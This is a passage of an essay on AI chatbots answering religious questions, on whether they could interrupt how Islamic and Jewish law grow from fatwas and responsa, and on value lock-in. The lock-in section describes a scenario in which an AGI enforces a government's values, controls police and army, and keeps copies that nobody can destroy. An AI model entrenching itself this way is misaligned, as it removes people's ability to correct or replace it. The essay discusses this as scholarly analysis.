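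The study covers only one topic. Jan asked each question once, all in one session, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with much stronger models. The questions were also unusual. A Muslim considering a yoga class will probably ask whether they may go, not what an institution in Zambia has ruled. The study therefore can't show how well ChatGPT would advise that person, or whether a local imam would do better.

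### Which functions could AI take on?

| Function | Could AI do it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and reporting rulings | It could take this on | Others can check the answer against the source |
| Asking about circumstances | It could take on most of this | It can ask, but has less to go on in judging the reply |
| Applying local custom | It could take on part of this | Some customs exist only in local memory |
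| Fitting the answer to the person | It could imitate this | It lacks the standing to excuse someone from the usual rule |
| Following up | It could imitate this | It can ask how things went, but has no place in the community |
| Answering for the ruling | The tradition reserves this for persons | Only a person can be answerable before God |
| Absolving a sin, or giving a binding ruling on one case | The tradition reserves this for persons | The effect depends on who is speaking |

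The middle rows are the most likely to cause trouble. A chatbot could copy Ibn Abbas's method quite well, and might even be better than some muftis at guessing what a user intends to do. But when it tells someone that the usual rule doesn't apply to them, no qualified person has made that decision. Many users won't notice the difference and some won't care, so AI could replace the mufti for them without meeting any of the conditions for being one.

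Religious authorities could decide that fatwas from a system supervised by a mufti are valid, much as they came to accept answers by telephone. The requirement that a priest give absolution is less likely to change, because Catholics believe that priests receive the power to absolve through ordination.

### When there is no good local authority

All this assumes there is a mufti, priest or rabbi to ask. A Muslim in a small Norwegian town may live hours from the nearest scholar, and a family deciding whether to take a dying mother off a ventilator may not have time to reach one. *E-Fatwa in the AI Age*, from Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta, describes Muslim minorities' need for accessible guidance as more urgent than ever and asks for guidance that suits their context. Ahmed (2024) reviewed earlier research in *Fatwā and AI* and also expects AI to help people in remote areas, but wants muftis to keep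 their traditional role in person.

For many people, the realistic alternative to AI is a telephone fatwa service or a website, whose muftis may be far away. Skovgaard-Petersen notes that one site, Islamonline, tried to restore some context by looking for a mufti who lived in the asker's country. But someone searching an archive of old fatwas has to decide alone whether an answer to a stranger applies to them. A chatbot that prompts the user to explain what the husband meant by "go back to your family" would improve on that, if it gets the law right.

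Local authorities can also use what they know against the person asking. Nadi Ahmad found that the muftis at Dar Al-Ifta worked hard to save marriages and supported women only when their requests fitted socially accepted positions. The muftis repeatedly told couples that a husband owes his wife financial support and that she owes him obedience. Some women still gained more from the muftis than they would have from the courts. But a wife who wants to leave may not benefit from a mufti's knowledge of local custom if he intends to uphold it.

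Caeiro finds that wives in difficult marriages, exploited workers and citizens suffering under an unjust state are much more likely than the people they complain about to approach a mufti. They hope to use his answer to improve their position, and the internet helps by letting them look for a mufti outside their own country. AI might help too, but a wife is unlikely to sway her husband with a reply from ChatGPT, whereas she might with a fatwa from a scholar he respects.

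The state can also limit what a mufti says. The Egyptian Gazette's *Egypt's new fatwa law*, an opinion piece in favour of the law, explains that only the country's highest religious bodies may now issue public fatwas. *Rethinking Modern Fatwa Typology* describes Dar Al-Ifta as more inclined than al-Azhar's Fatwa Council to serve the government's programmes, and finds that the two often disagree. A believer in Cairo who distrusts one body can ask the other, but neither is independent of the state.

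Privacy may be the strongest reason to ask a machine. A teenager who thinks he is gay may not want to tell a rabbi who eats with his parents every Friday. A woman whose priest has abused her can't be expected to go to him about it, and canon law makes it a crime for a priest to use confession to solicit sex. A chatbot won't gossip or look shocked. Religious traditions recognised the need for privacy long ago, which is one reason confessionals have a grille. A priest who directly reveals what he heard in confession is automatically excommunicated, but a company may store what the teenager typed, and a court can order it to hand over the record.

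## How do ordinary questions change a tradition, and could AI interrupt that?

In Islamic and Jewish law, scholars have long made new rulings in response to ordinary people's problems, and some of those rulings ended up in the law books. AI could interrupt this if people took new kinds of problems to chatbots and scholars never heard about them. But scholars also learn of new problems in other ways, and no one seems to have measured yet whether either tradition has slowed down.

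### From a question to a law book

Hallaq's *From Fatwās to Furūʿ* (1994) challenged historians' earlier view that Islamic law grew rigid after its first few centuries and lost touch with society. (*Furūʿ* are the detailed rules of the law.) His *Authority, Continuity, and Change in Islamic Law* (2001) traces how a fatwa on a real problem could become part of a legal school's doctrine.

One such fatwa came from Ibn Rushd, a jurist in Cordoba who died in 1126 and was the grandfather of the philosopher Averroes. Two men had fought, and one of them, Abd al-Malik, had been wounded with a knife. He and a relative went after his attacker but met the attacker's brother instead. The relative held the brother and said "Strike to kill", and Abd al-Malik wounded him fatally. The attacker now wanted Abd al-Malik executed, and Ibn Rushd was asked whether this could happen before Abd al-Malik's own wound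 had healed. He said no. If Abd al-Malik died of the wound, his family would have a claim of their own, and an early execution would make it impossible to tell whether the wound would have killed him. Ibn Rushd said all three surviving men should wait in jail.

Muftis or their students collected answers like this, often in the order the questions had arrived, and editors later rearranged them by subject. Writers of law manuals then removed whatever did not affect the ruling and shortened the rest. When al-Hattab, a sixteenth-century Maliki, put this case into a commentary, he left out the men's names and the knife. His version cut the Arabic text from 248 words to 110 and turned a fight between particular people into a general rule about wounded killers.

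Most fatwas never entered the manuals. Manual authors wanted new cases that people needed, so they left out fatwas that only repeated a settled rule. Someone who asked a mufti whether touching a spouse breaks purity would therefore have added nothing to the law.

A new opinion could also enter the books without prevailing. In 1122 a man with young children was murdered in Cordoba. The settled Maliki rule let the victim's adult male relatives demand execution, and they did. Ibn Rushd held that the choice belonged to the children, who should be allowed to grow up and then decide between execution, compensation and pardon. When students questioned this, he wrote a long defence.

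Ibn Arafa, a later Maliki, dismissed the opinion as weak. Al-Hattab also rejected it, and cut the 1,218-word defence to about 90 words, leaving out its main arguments. But Ibn Salmun al-Kinani, who died in 1365, gave it 320 words and treated it at least as favourably as the settled rule. Hallaq concludes that Maliki judges and muftis then had a second option.

### May a teacher charge for teaching the Qur'an?

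Abu Hanifa and his two leading pupils held that nobody could take wages for an act of worship, and early Hanafis applied this to teaching the Qur'an. Katz (2026) explains in *Constructing 19th-century Hanafī authority* that later Hanafis let teachers charge because they thought teaching might otherwise die out. The early Islamic state had paid Qur'an teachers a stipend, but the stipends had stopped and religious commitment had weakened. Some Hanafis made further exceptions for teaching law and leading prayers.

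By the nineteenth century, many Muslims were also paying professionals to recite the Qur'an and donate the religious merit to a dead relative. After an outbreak of plague, many Syrians left bequests for this purpose, and in 1814 the Damascus jurist Ibn Abidin wrote a treatise against it. He argued that paid teaching was allowed only out of necessity, that paid recitation was not necessary, and that the custom's popularity did not justify it. He added that someone who recited for money earned no merit to give away, and that the fee came out of money that belonged to the heirs, some of them orphans.

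Elsewhere Ibn Abidin gave custom much more weight. In an 1827 treatise, parts of which are translated in Mundy's *On reading two epistles of Muhammad Amin Ibn ‘Abidin of Damascus* (2018), he writes that earlier jurists based many rulings on the customs of their day and would have ruled differently had they lived in his. A mufti who followed the old books and ignored how people now lived could do more harm than good. So he thought the law should respond to changes in people's lives, but not that it should approve whatever people had started doing.

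He also had to explain why so many Hanafi books disagreed with him about recitation. He argued that a fourteenth-century author had confused reciting the Qur'an with teaching it, and that later authors had copied the mistake. He warned that as many as twenty books could repeat one man's error. His treatise did not end the argument, since two other leading Hanafis of the century wrote treatises defending the opposite view.

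### The same path in Jewish law

Rabbis' responsa reached the codes in much the same way. One Friday in sixteenth-century Kraków, a groom refused to go ahead with his wedding because the bride, a poor orphan, was short of her dowry. By the time the two sides agreed, the Sabbath had begun, and Jews do not normally marry on the Sabbath. Moses Isserles, who wrote the glosses on Karo's code, performed the wedding anyway and defended his decision in a responsum.

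His gloss on the subject says that in an emergency people rely on a more lenient opinion, to spare a couple from shame. It mentions families who can't settle the dowry until Friday night but leaves out the orphan, much as al-Hattab's version of the fight leaves out the knife.

Responsa continued to inform the code after Isserles. In the nineteenth century Abraham Eisenstadt summarised many of them in *Pithei Teshuvah*, arranged in the order of Karo's rulings, and printers set it on the same page as the code. A rabbi who looked up an old rule could see what later rabbis had decided when someone brought them an awkward case.

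A Catholic priest's advice usually goes unrecorded, and Catholic teaching changes mainly through popes and councils. Therefore, the argument that AI could cause stagnation by taking over people's questions applies best to traditions that build on recorded cases.

### The argument for stagnation

Suppose a company offers, for a monthly fee, to have a synthetic copy of a dead man's voice recite the Qur'an on his behalf. His daughter wants to know whether this earns him any merit. The argument then has four steps:

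1. She asks a chatbot, so no jurist hears about the problem.
2. The chatbot draws its answer from past texts, whose authors never considered a synthetic reciter.
3. No scholar signs the answer or disputes it.
4. Nobody records it as a precedent, so the next person who asks starts from the same old texts.

If this happened with enough new problems, the law books would stop growing while people's lives went on changing.

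### Would jurists stop hearing about new problems?

The first step is weaker than it looks. Hallaq finds that in the fatwa collections that keep the original questions, most came from judges and other muftis. Many of these questions began as disputes between ordinary people, but such disputes may still reach court even if people consult a chatbot. Ibn Abidin also didn't need anyone to ask him about paid recitation, because he could see what people were putting in their wills.

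A jurist also needs to hear about a problem only once to start thinking about it. Suppose chatbots take 80% of all questions and each person chooses independently whom to ask. If one person has a particular problem, the chance that a jurist hears about it is 20%. If five people have it, the chance that at least one of them asks a jurist is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With twenty people it is 99%. Chatbots could therefore take most questions while nearly every common new problem still reached a jurist.

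Jurists would be more likely to miss rare problems. They would also be more likely to miss embarrassing ones, because everyone with the same problem might prefer to ask a chatbot. Jurists would also find it harder to tell which problems were common. Qadikhan, a twelfth-century Hanafi, filled his collection with cases that came up often or that people needed answered. A mufti who hears about one synthetic reciter may reasonably treat it as a curiosity, even if thousands of families are paying for one.

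Some changes in the law hardly depend on the public's questions. When a medieval judge wrote to a judge in another town, for instance to help someone collect a debt, all four Sunni schools required two witnesses to vouch for the letter. From about the eleventh century, judges in Muslim Spain and north-west Africa began to accept letters based on the handwriting alone. After judges had adopted this practice, the jurist Ibn al-Munasif admitted that it departed from Maliki doctrine, but justified it because witnesses who could make the journey were hard to find.

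Governments change the law too. Mundy describes a nineteenth-century Ottoman decree that gave daughters the same rights as sons to inherit the use of state-owned farmland. The empire's chief mufti, a former student of Ibn Abidin, issued the accompanying instructions. Chatbots would not have stopped either change.

### Is it a problem if the answer comes from old texts?

Jurists also draw their answers from old texts. Ibn Abidin's treatise on recitation lists more than fifty works and consists largely of quotations from them. He wrote that new reasoning by analogy had not been permitted for about eight centuries. Katz nonetheless calls the treatise a complex and original legal argument. A capable language model could also combine old texts into a new and possibly good argument about synthetic reciters.

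A more serious danger is that a chatbot will follow an old rule when the reason for it no longer holds, or miss the reason for an exception. It might tell a village teacher not to charge for Qur'an lessons because it retrieved only the early Hanafi ban, or approve of paying for recitation because it retrieved only the later exception.

Giving the model more books won't necessarily help. If twenty of them repeat the fourteenth-century mistake, a system that judges rulings by how often they appear will treat the mistake as well supported. Ibn Abidin caught it by tracing where each author got the ruling. AI might be good at this, but someone would have to ask for it, and a daughter with a question about her father probably wouldn't.

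### Can a tradition use answers that nobody signs?

The strongest part of the argument is that AI answers have no named author. Ibn Arafa could call Ibn Rushd's opinion weak, and Ibn Salmun could reconsider it, because the opinion was known and came from a jurist whose judgement they respected. If a thousand people ask chatbots about synthetic reciters, they may get a thousand slightly different private answers. A scholar who disagrees has no particular text to refute, and can write about the problem itself only after finding out that people are asking about it.

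Most human answers are also lost, including those that muftis in Cairo give aloud. But a mufti can notice that a case is new, worry about it, and mention it to a colleague or write it down, whereas a chatbot usually just answers the question.

The fourth step is the easiest to fix. Companies that store conversations may already have a larger record of religious questions than any mufti's register. A company could count how many people asked about synthetic reciters in a month and send the figure, without names, to fatwa councils. This is technically possible, since Anthropic already classifies conversations by subject for its research. But users might object, and companies have little reason to do it.

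A log of questions and answers would still not be precedent. Someone qualified would have to decide which answers were right, as jurists did when they wrote the manuals. Without that review, the feedback loop could make the answers look like settled opinion even though no jurist had considered them.

### How could AI help a tradition develop?

AI could help scholars find opinions that their predecessors had set aside. In Ibn Abidin's Damascus, people borrowed and repaid coins by counting them, but the coins varied in how much gold or silver they contained. Under the usual Hanafi rule, which went by weight, nearly everyone who borrowed money was practising usury. Ibn Abidin found a solution in an opinion that most Hanafis had neglected for centuries. Abu Yusuf, one of Abu Hanifa's two leading pupils, had held that the Prophet specified weight only because that was the custom of the time, so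 the rule could change with the custom.

A tool that could search every surviving law book might find such opinions in minutes. Scholars would need to check them, since models working from memory are unreliable about which jurists a law book cites.

Scholars are also testing AI as a research assistant. IslamOnline's August 2026 review describes a 2025 book by Samar al-Saafi, who tried chatbots including ChatGPT and Gemini. The chatbots invented material, distorted texts and made errors of method. Al-Saafi still thinks AI can usefully collect and arrange evidence, as long as a jurist makes the ruling. Using AI this way could shorten the wait for rulings on new questions. It could also make jurists' reasoning more alike if they all used the same assistant.

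AI could open legal study to people whom seminaries have excluded, including many women. The traditional requirements may be less demanding than they sound. In *Was the Gate of Ijtihad Closed?*, Hallaq (1984) summarises what the jurist al-Ghazali (d. 1111) expected of someone practising *ijtihad*. They had to know the 500 Qur'anic verses that bear on law but didn't have to memorise them, and they could consult a reliable hadith collection. They could also work on a single problem without mastering the whole law.

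The student can get the texts on a laptop, but would still need Arabic, training in legal method, and a community willing to accept the result. AI might help teach Arabic and legal method, but it can't provide that community.

### An earlier story of a frozen tradition

Western scholars have previously claimed that Islamic law froze. Joseph Schacht, one of its best-known historians, wrote that by about the year 900 jurists felt they had settled all the essential questions. In his account, they gradually agreed that nobody was qualified for independent reasoning (*ijtihad*) any longer, and that from then on they could only explain and apply earlier decisions. Historians called this the closing of the gate of *ijtihad*, and some used it to explain the decline of Islamic culture as a whole.

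In the 1984 article, Hallaq read the legal texts in chronological order and called such accounts "entirely baseless and inaccurate". He found that jurists capable of *ijtihad* had existed at nearly all times and kept using it to develop the law after the schools formed. He found no mention of a closed gate until about the start of the twelfth century. Even then, jurists could not agree on what the phrase meant, according to the abstract of *Was the Gate of Ijtihad Closed?*.

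In *The Closing of the Door of Ijtihad* (1992), Vogel suggests that scholars had spent little time on how Islamic law was applied partly because of assumptions such as the belief that the law was frozen. Others were by then reading late court records and legal documents. Researchers could easily repeat the mistake with AI if they assume that chatbots must freeze a tradition and then never count its new rulings.

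Ibn Abidin believed that one kind of fresh reasoning had ended long before his time, yet he wrote original arguments and helped to change how Hanafis dealt with money. What jurists say about their own freedom is therefore a poor guide to whether the law is changing. Comparing their rulings is a better way to tell.

### What would show that a tradition was slowing down?

Recent work on AI and fatwas mostly evaluates the answers or proposes rules for giving them. Atallah, for example, cites research that compares AI answers with official fatwas, and a set of ethical guidelines for muftis who use AI. Al-Saafi's tests also evaluate answers. None of this shows whether jurists are receiving fewer new problems or taking longer to rule on them. Barna's finding about pastors who prepare for Bible study with AI doesn't show stagnation either, since pastors can prepare faster without teaching anything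 new. So no one appears to have measured stagnation caused by AI.

Fatwa offices could start to measure whether AI is interrupting this process by separately counting the questions for which they have no existing ruling. A fall in the total number of questions would be weak evidence, because people might be taking only routine questions to chatbots.

| All questions | Questions with no existing ruling | What it would suggest |
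|---|---|---|
| Fall | Stay the same or rise | Chatbots are taking routine questions, and jurists may have more time for new ones |
| Fall | Fall | Jurists may be missing new problems, especially if chatbot records show that people are still asking about them |
| Stay the same | Fall | People may be taking new problems elsewhere, or fewer new problems may be arising |

Researchers could also measure how long jurists take to address new questions. For each new medical procedure or financial product, they could record when it became available and when a qualified jurist first published a reasoned ruling on it. They could then compare these delays before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and between communities that use chatbots a lot and those that don't. They should count published disagreements too, because the delay would also be short if every council issued the same AI-drafted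 ruling within a week, with no argument like the one over Ibn Rushd's fatwa.

The slowest measure is whether new rulings enter the manuals that later jurists rely on. Ibn Salmun, who treated Ibn Rushd's opinion favourably, died more than two centuries after the murder in Cordoba. Counts of new questions could show a change within a few years if the offices have dated records from before chatbots became popular for comparison.

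## Is this a case of value lock-in and lost moral progress?

If jurists miss new problems for a generation, they can catch up later. Lock-in would be worse because it would be very hard to reverse. Asking chatbots religious questions probably won't cause lock-in by itself, but it could leave a tradition with fewer people able to spot its mistakes, and it could make it easier for a government to impose lock-in deliberately.

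### The example of ancient China

The philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) popularized the idea of value lock-in. The book compares history to molten glass, which can be blown into many shapes while hot but is much harder to change once it cools. MacAskill's main example is the Hundred Schools of Thought, a period of war and intellectual rivalry in China that ended in the third century BC.

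A Happier World's video based on the book describes three of the schools. Confucians taught respect for parents and obedience to rulers, Legalists wanted harsh punishments and a strong state, and Mohists thought people should care about others as much as themselves. In 221 BC the state of Qin, which favoured Legalism, conquered its rivals. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Ancient Chinese Philosophy*, the Qin emperor ordered the other schools' books burned around 213 BC, and some survived only because people hid them. The Qin dynasty fell a few years later. Confucianism then rose under the Han dynasty, and later dynasties embraced it until 1912.

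Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, quotes MacAskill's view that we are living through "the global equivalent of the Hundred Schools of Thought". Many moral worldviews compete and none has won, but AI could end the competition. MacAskill thinks writing let ideas influence society for thousands of years, and AI could extend this to millions.

The Chinese example is less clear-cut than it sounds. University of Arkansas' *Historian Argues Confucianism Emerged After Reign of Emperor Wu* describes a book in which Liang Cai argues that Confucianism became the prevailing ideology only after Wu died in 87 BC, later than historians had usually thought. Confucianism also kept changing. MacAskill says it was locked in by the Song dynasty, but that was when Zhu Xi reworked it so thoroughly that historians call the result Neo-Confucianism. About three centuries later, Wang Yangming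 challenged Zhu Xi's ideas. A school of thought can therefore dominate for a very long time without stagnating.

The same is true of A Happier World's other examples, Christianity and Islam, which it counts as locked in partly because the Bible and the Qur'an still sell well. Luther and Zwingli read the same Bible but founded separate churches.

Schliesser objects that MacAskill treats technology as the cause of lock-in and largely ignores institutions. Writing did not limit the number of ideas people could express, and the Hundred Schools flourished partly because no empire controlled China. This suggests that, for religion, the survival of rival seminaries, courts and fatwa councils alongside chatbots matters more than whether people use chatbots.

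### How could AI make values last?

The most detailed argument is in *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. MacAskill summarises their argument in a newer essay, Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

On their definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. A locked-in feature can still change. Suppose that after 2040 it was almost certain that Muslims would only ever follow the Hanafi or the Shafi'i rule on touching a spouse. They might switch between the two for centuries, but the loss of the other positions would be locked in.

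Rulers have often tried to fix their subjects' religion in place. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. She died in 1558, and her half-sister Elizabeth I soon outlawed the Mass and penalised people who stayed away from Anglican services. Mary could not choose her successor's beliefs or supervise England after her death.

AGI might remove both limits. A government could write a constitution, train an AGI to enforce it, and give that AGI control of the police and army. It could store copies in several places so that nobody could destroy them all. The enforcing AGIs might drift from their original goals as they kept learning, so the government could periodically reload the original AGI to check them. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. A religious state could do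 the same with a code of rulings and an artificial mufti.

A government would not need this whole system at the start. If it could secure its power for ten years, it might use that time to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

The economist Robin Hanson doubts much of this in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He argues that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values change a great deal, and that software also changes and decays. This is a reasonable criticism of the claim that lasting a long time makes values stable, but it is weaker against a system whose designers keep an exact copy of the original to check for change. Hanson also worries about MacAskill's remedies, because a central power strong enough to protect moral debate and limit competition between countries might itself cause lock-in.

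### Two routes to lock-in

In this scenario, somebody chooses the values and enforces them. People could also end up with one set of values without anyone intending it, through millions of ordinary conversations with similar AI systems.

| | Enforcement | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Someone with power uses AI to impose chosen values | People consult similar systems, and later systems learn from those people |
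| Speed | Possibly a few years, once AI can do the policing | Probably decades, because trained scholars and old habits last a long time |
| Reversibility | Very hard, because the designers try to prevent any reversal | Easier, as long as other teachers and books remain |
| Who could stop it | Rivals and citizens, mostly before the system is in place | Developers, scholars, governments and users, though none of them has a clear duty to |

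Hanson makes a similar distinction between a power that takes over and a decentralised competition that leaves the "fittest" values most common. A view can spread through drift without being fit in that sense. For example, a ruling on touch could spread because it is a chatbot's default answer, even if it doesn't help its followers prosper or have more children.

Religious consultation belongs to the second route. A man who asks a chatbot whether he must wash again isn't trying to make everyone follow the Shafi'i school, and the company that made the chatbot probably isn't either. This makes drift less frightening than enforcement, but in one respect harder to oppose. English Catholics knew who had banned the Mass, but if the Maliki position on touch slowly disappears from daily practice, there may be no decision to protest against, and one Maliki who keeps asking a local teacher will make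 almost no difference.

The evidence that drift leads to lock-in is also thin. The formal model has a trust threshold but does not show whether real chatbots exceed it, and the results from WildChat were mixed.

### The argument from unseen error

Lock-in would matter less if people already had the right values. But *short summary of what we owe the future* argues that we probably hold some bad ones without noticing, because our ancestors found it natural to hold values that now seem unconscionable. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill similarly asked whether people in a hundred years might find that today's thinkers, himself included, had got major things wrong.

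*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that people can never specify everything they value, so any values they build a powerful AI to enforce will leave out something that later generations consider important. Its example is the welfare of digital minds, which an AI designed in 2026 might ignore.

Traditions can correct themselves, as the Quakers did on slavery. In 1688 four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent their fellow Quakers a petition against slavery, but the meetings that received it took no action. Fifty years later Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who had seen slavery in Barbados, went to the Quakers' yearly meeting with a hollowed-out book containing a bladder of red juice. He ran a sword through it and splashed the people nearby to show them the blood on their hands. Quakers disowned him. But in 1758 the yearly meeting began to discipline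 members who traded in slaves, and in 1776 it forbade members to own slaves.

A chatbot trained on what Quakers had written by 1738 would probably have told a worried slave owner to treat his slaves kindly and teach them religion. That was respectable advice at the time. If most Quakers had taken their doubts to the chatbot and accepted its answer, Lay and the more diplomatic campaigners who followed him would have had a smaller audience.

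There is a good argument that a tradition which loses its dissenters also loses the corrections they would have made, but it needs two qualifications. Most dissenters are wrong, and some want to make things worse, so losing a dissenter doesn't always mean losing a correction. Dissenters must also be able to persuade people. If AI left a few of them writing blogs that no scholar or congregation read, the tradition would keep its variety but lose much of the benefit.

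### What did ProgressGym measure?

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an attempt to turn this worry into a test that AI researchers could run. It was designed to test whether developers could train an AI to keep up with moral change, or even anticipate it, instead of reinforcing the values of its own time. Qiu later co-wrote the study of the feedback loop that used WildChat.

They collected 38 gigabytes of books, laws and other texts dating from 1221 to 2022, then trained a small and a large version of the language model Llama 3 on each century's texts. This gave them 18 models to stand in for people from nine centuries. They questioned the models about moral dilemmas, values and worldviews, and summarised each model's answers as a list of 19 numbers. They could then compare the lists to measure how similar any two models' values were.

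The researchers set three tests for an AI that learns from these artificial people as the centuries pass:

- In PG-Follow, the AI has to stay close to the values of the current century.
- In PG-Predict, it scores more for being close to the values of later centuries.
- In PG-Coevolve, the AI also influences the artificial people, whom the researchers retrain on its answers. The score depends on how close those people's values come to the values of later centuries.

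The third test is the closest to the feedback loop, and its scoring shows how the researchers define progress. For each century, they take the closest match between the AI-influenced people and that century or any later one, then add up the results. If there were only three centuries, people who exactly match the third would score 1 each time, for a total of 3. People who match the first exactly, the second at 0.8 and the third at 0.6 would score 1 + 0.8 + 0.6, or 2.4. The second group loses points for keeping the older values, whether or not those values were better.

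Qiu and colleagues call their approach value-neutral because they don't decide in advance which values count as progress, but they assume that later values are better. The Atlantic slave trade grew enormously between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries. If English writers became more accepting of it over that period, an AI that encouraged people to accept it early could have gained points.

The results so far provide little evidence about lock-in. In the third test, an AI that updated to each century's values scored 38.6 with the first training method and 36.7 with the second. An AI that tried to project past changes into the future scored 39.0 with the second method, but with the first it stopped following instructions properly, so the researchers could not score it. They did not report a score for an AI that kept the same values throughout, which would have been the obvious way to measure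 the harm from freezing them.

The researchers describe the results as exploratory and admit that the historical models reflected historical values only to a limited extent. This is unsurprising, since the models were built on Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text. Nearly all the historical text was also in English, so the test covers very little of how Muslim or Jewish scholars changed their minds.

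### Whose idea of progress?

Many believers would reject ProgressGym's measure. The view that history tends towards freedom became prominent in the Enlightenment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*. A well-known hadith expresses nearly the opposite view, ranking Muhammad's generation as the best, followed by the next two. Qiu and colleagues found that religion became much less prominent in their texts after the seventeenth century, which a secular reader may see as progress and a devout Christian as a loss.

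Philosophers also disagree about the standard for moral progress. *Bounded Morality* (2026) defines moral progress only relative to a fixed moral objective, which leaves open who chooses that objective. *Trust the Process* examines Rahel Jaeggi's proposal to treat progress as a process of learning from experience that blocks certain kinds of regression, partly to avoid judging other cultures by a colonial standard. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) argues that human morality is too plural and too dependent on history for the idea of a universally moral AI to be well defined.

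*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) discusses an argument by Klincewicz and Frank that any AI adviser implicitly takes a position on whether moral facts exist independently of people. If the adviser assumes they do, it may mistake the biases in its training for moral facts. If it assumes morality depends on human attitudes, its advice may seem arbitrary.

The best reply is to judge each tradition by its own standard. Another well-known hadith promises that God will send someone to renew the religion at the start of every century, so even Muslims who regard the first generation as the best expect later ones to need correction. When Ahmad Bey, the ruler of Tunis, abolished slavery in 1846, he justified this to scholars under Islamic law, arguing that owners were not treating slaves as the law required and that many of the slaves might be Muslims, whom nobody could lawfully have enslaved. The city's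 leading Hanafi and Maliki muftis supported him.

On this approach, AI does harm if it prevents corrections that a tradition's own scholars would accept after hearing the arguments. This claim is narrower than "AI will end moral progress", but people can accept it without agreeing that the twenty-first century is morally better than the seventh.

A believer might raise a serious objection to treating every delay as a loss: a tradition's main duty is to preserve what it has received, and slow change is a good sign. But preserving a teaching also takes judgement. The muftis al-Qarafi criticised for following outdated books on divorce were not preserving the law's purpose. Someone who values continuity also has reason to worry about drift, since a chatbot that tells Malikis to follow a blend of the four schools doesn't preserve the Maliki tradition.

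### Is disagreement worth keeping?

Diversity of belief isn't good in itself. Few people would want to preserve a minority that defended slavery just to keep opinion diverse, and a chatbot that invents hadith makes beliefs more diverse by misleading people. Some diversity also comes with terrible suffering. Schliesser points out that historians also call the age of the Hundred Schools the Warring States period, though he thinks pluralism can exist without constant war.

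In a passage quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), MacAskill writes that it would be better to remove the risk of lock-in altogether, but that if lock-in is going to happen, people should push for values that are open-minded and "morally exploratory". He does not favour variety for its own sake. A Happier World notes that preventing lock-in is paradoxical, because it means locking in some values, such as reason and empathy.

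The better defence of disagreement is that nobody knows in advance which minority view will turn out to be useful. When Hanafi jurists first defended their reading of the verse on touch, nobody could have predicted that a Shafi'i mufti's office in Malaysia would later rely on it. But this argument supports preserving only views that somebody has argued for and others can examine, not answers that a chatbot made up.

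### Freezing, or everyone changing at once?

AI systems may change too quickly to freeze a tradition. Companies replace their main models every few months, and a new model's answers may follow a different school. Believers could then face instability instead of lock-in, with millions switching from one ruling on touch to another after an update.

This objection counts heavily against the simplest version of the worry. But successive models can differ on details and still share a limited range of answers. Wingate and colleagues found that most models seldom mention religion in everyday advice. If new models also seldom mention it, replacing models frequently won't bring religious advice back. A permanent narrowing of the range could still count as lock-in under Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition.

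An AI's influence can also lead people to stop using it. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models people who let an AI restrict their own actions so that others can trust them to cooperate. Some of these people are selfish, and others cooperate only if they expect the same in return. The AI gets the second group to cooperate, but the selfish do better materially and become more common. If the population starts out mixed, people eventually stop using the AI altogether. The outcome can be better if people are allowed to refuse to deal with one another. The model is not about doctrine, but the AI in it changes people's values a great deal without freezing them, and it loses its users.

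### Could AI improve moral argument?

AI may help traditions find their mistakes faster. In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Clay and Ontiveros expect AI to speed up philosophical progress significantly and compare its possible effect on philosophy to that of writing. *AI as IA* (2025) describes two kinds of AI moral adviser: an expert that would know more than any human adviser we trust, and a Socratic questioner, proposed by Lara and Deckers, that would help users think more carefully for themselves.

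The second kind could be very good for religion. A student could ask it for the strongest Maliki argument on touch, try to answer that argument, and then hear how a Shafi'i would respond. Scholars could use it to look for rules whose original reasons no longer apply. A tradition that used AI this way might correct itself faster.

However, most people who ask whether they must wash before prayer want a quick answer so they can pray, and few will choose to be questioned first. Developers may therefore have little reason to make the Socratic version the default. A tradition may also have good arguments for change and still be slow to act on them. The Germantown petition had already made a powerful case against slavery, including an appeal to the rule that people should treat others as they wish to be treated. Quakers took nearly ninety more years to forbid slave ownership because many of them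 owned slaves or did not want to offend those who did. AI could have written better petitions, but somebody would still have had to persuade the slave owners.

AI might also help with persuasion, and its overall effect isn't necessarily bad. *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Progress* (Tiribelli, 2024) calls AI's effect on society's moral progress a missing debate. Researchers still have no good measure of whether AI speeds up or slows down moral correction.

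### How much of the worry survives for religion?

Drift alone is unlikely to lock in a religious tradition permanently. The major schools have libraries, seminaries and millions of followers, and scholars can revive a neglected opinion after centuries, as Ibn Abidin did with Abu Yusuf's view of coins. Lock-in would also require both homogenisation and stagnation, not just displacement.

A more modest worry still holds. A tradition can lose the people who keep a view alive even though its books remain. The Mohists' main text survived the Qin book burning, but their school died out. Scholars took a serious interest in the text again about two thousand years later, and anyone can now read it in translation, but there is still no Mohist community whose teachers could work out an answer to a new problem. A small school of Islamic law or a local Jewish custom could disappear in the same way if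 its last teachers had no students. The large schools are in much less danger.

Drift could also make enforcement easier. A ruler who wants to control religious teaching today has to deal with thousands of muftis, preachers and websites. If most people came to rely on three chatbots, the ruler could pressure three companies instead. Egypt already restricts who may issue public fatwas, and the fatwa council of the United Arab Emirates tells people to use only official sources. Neither policy amounts to lock-in, and both have ordinary motives, such as stopping unqualified people from giving dangerous advice. But if a government gave one official chatbot a ten-year monopoly and the next generation of muftis trained with it, few of them might know how to argue against the monopoly when it came up for renewal.

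## How can AI guidance preserve disagreement and refer people to human authorities?

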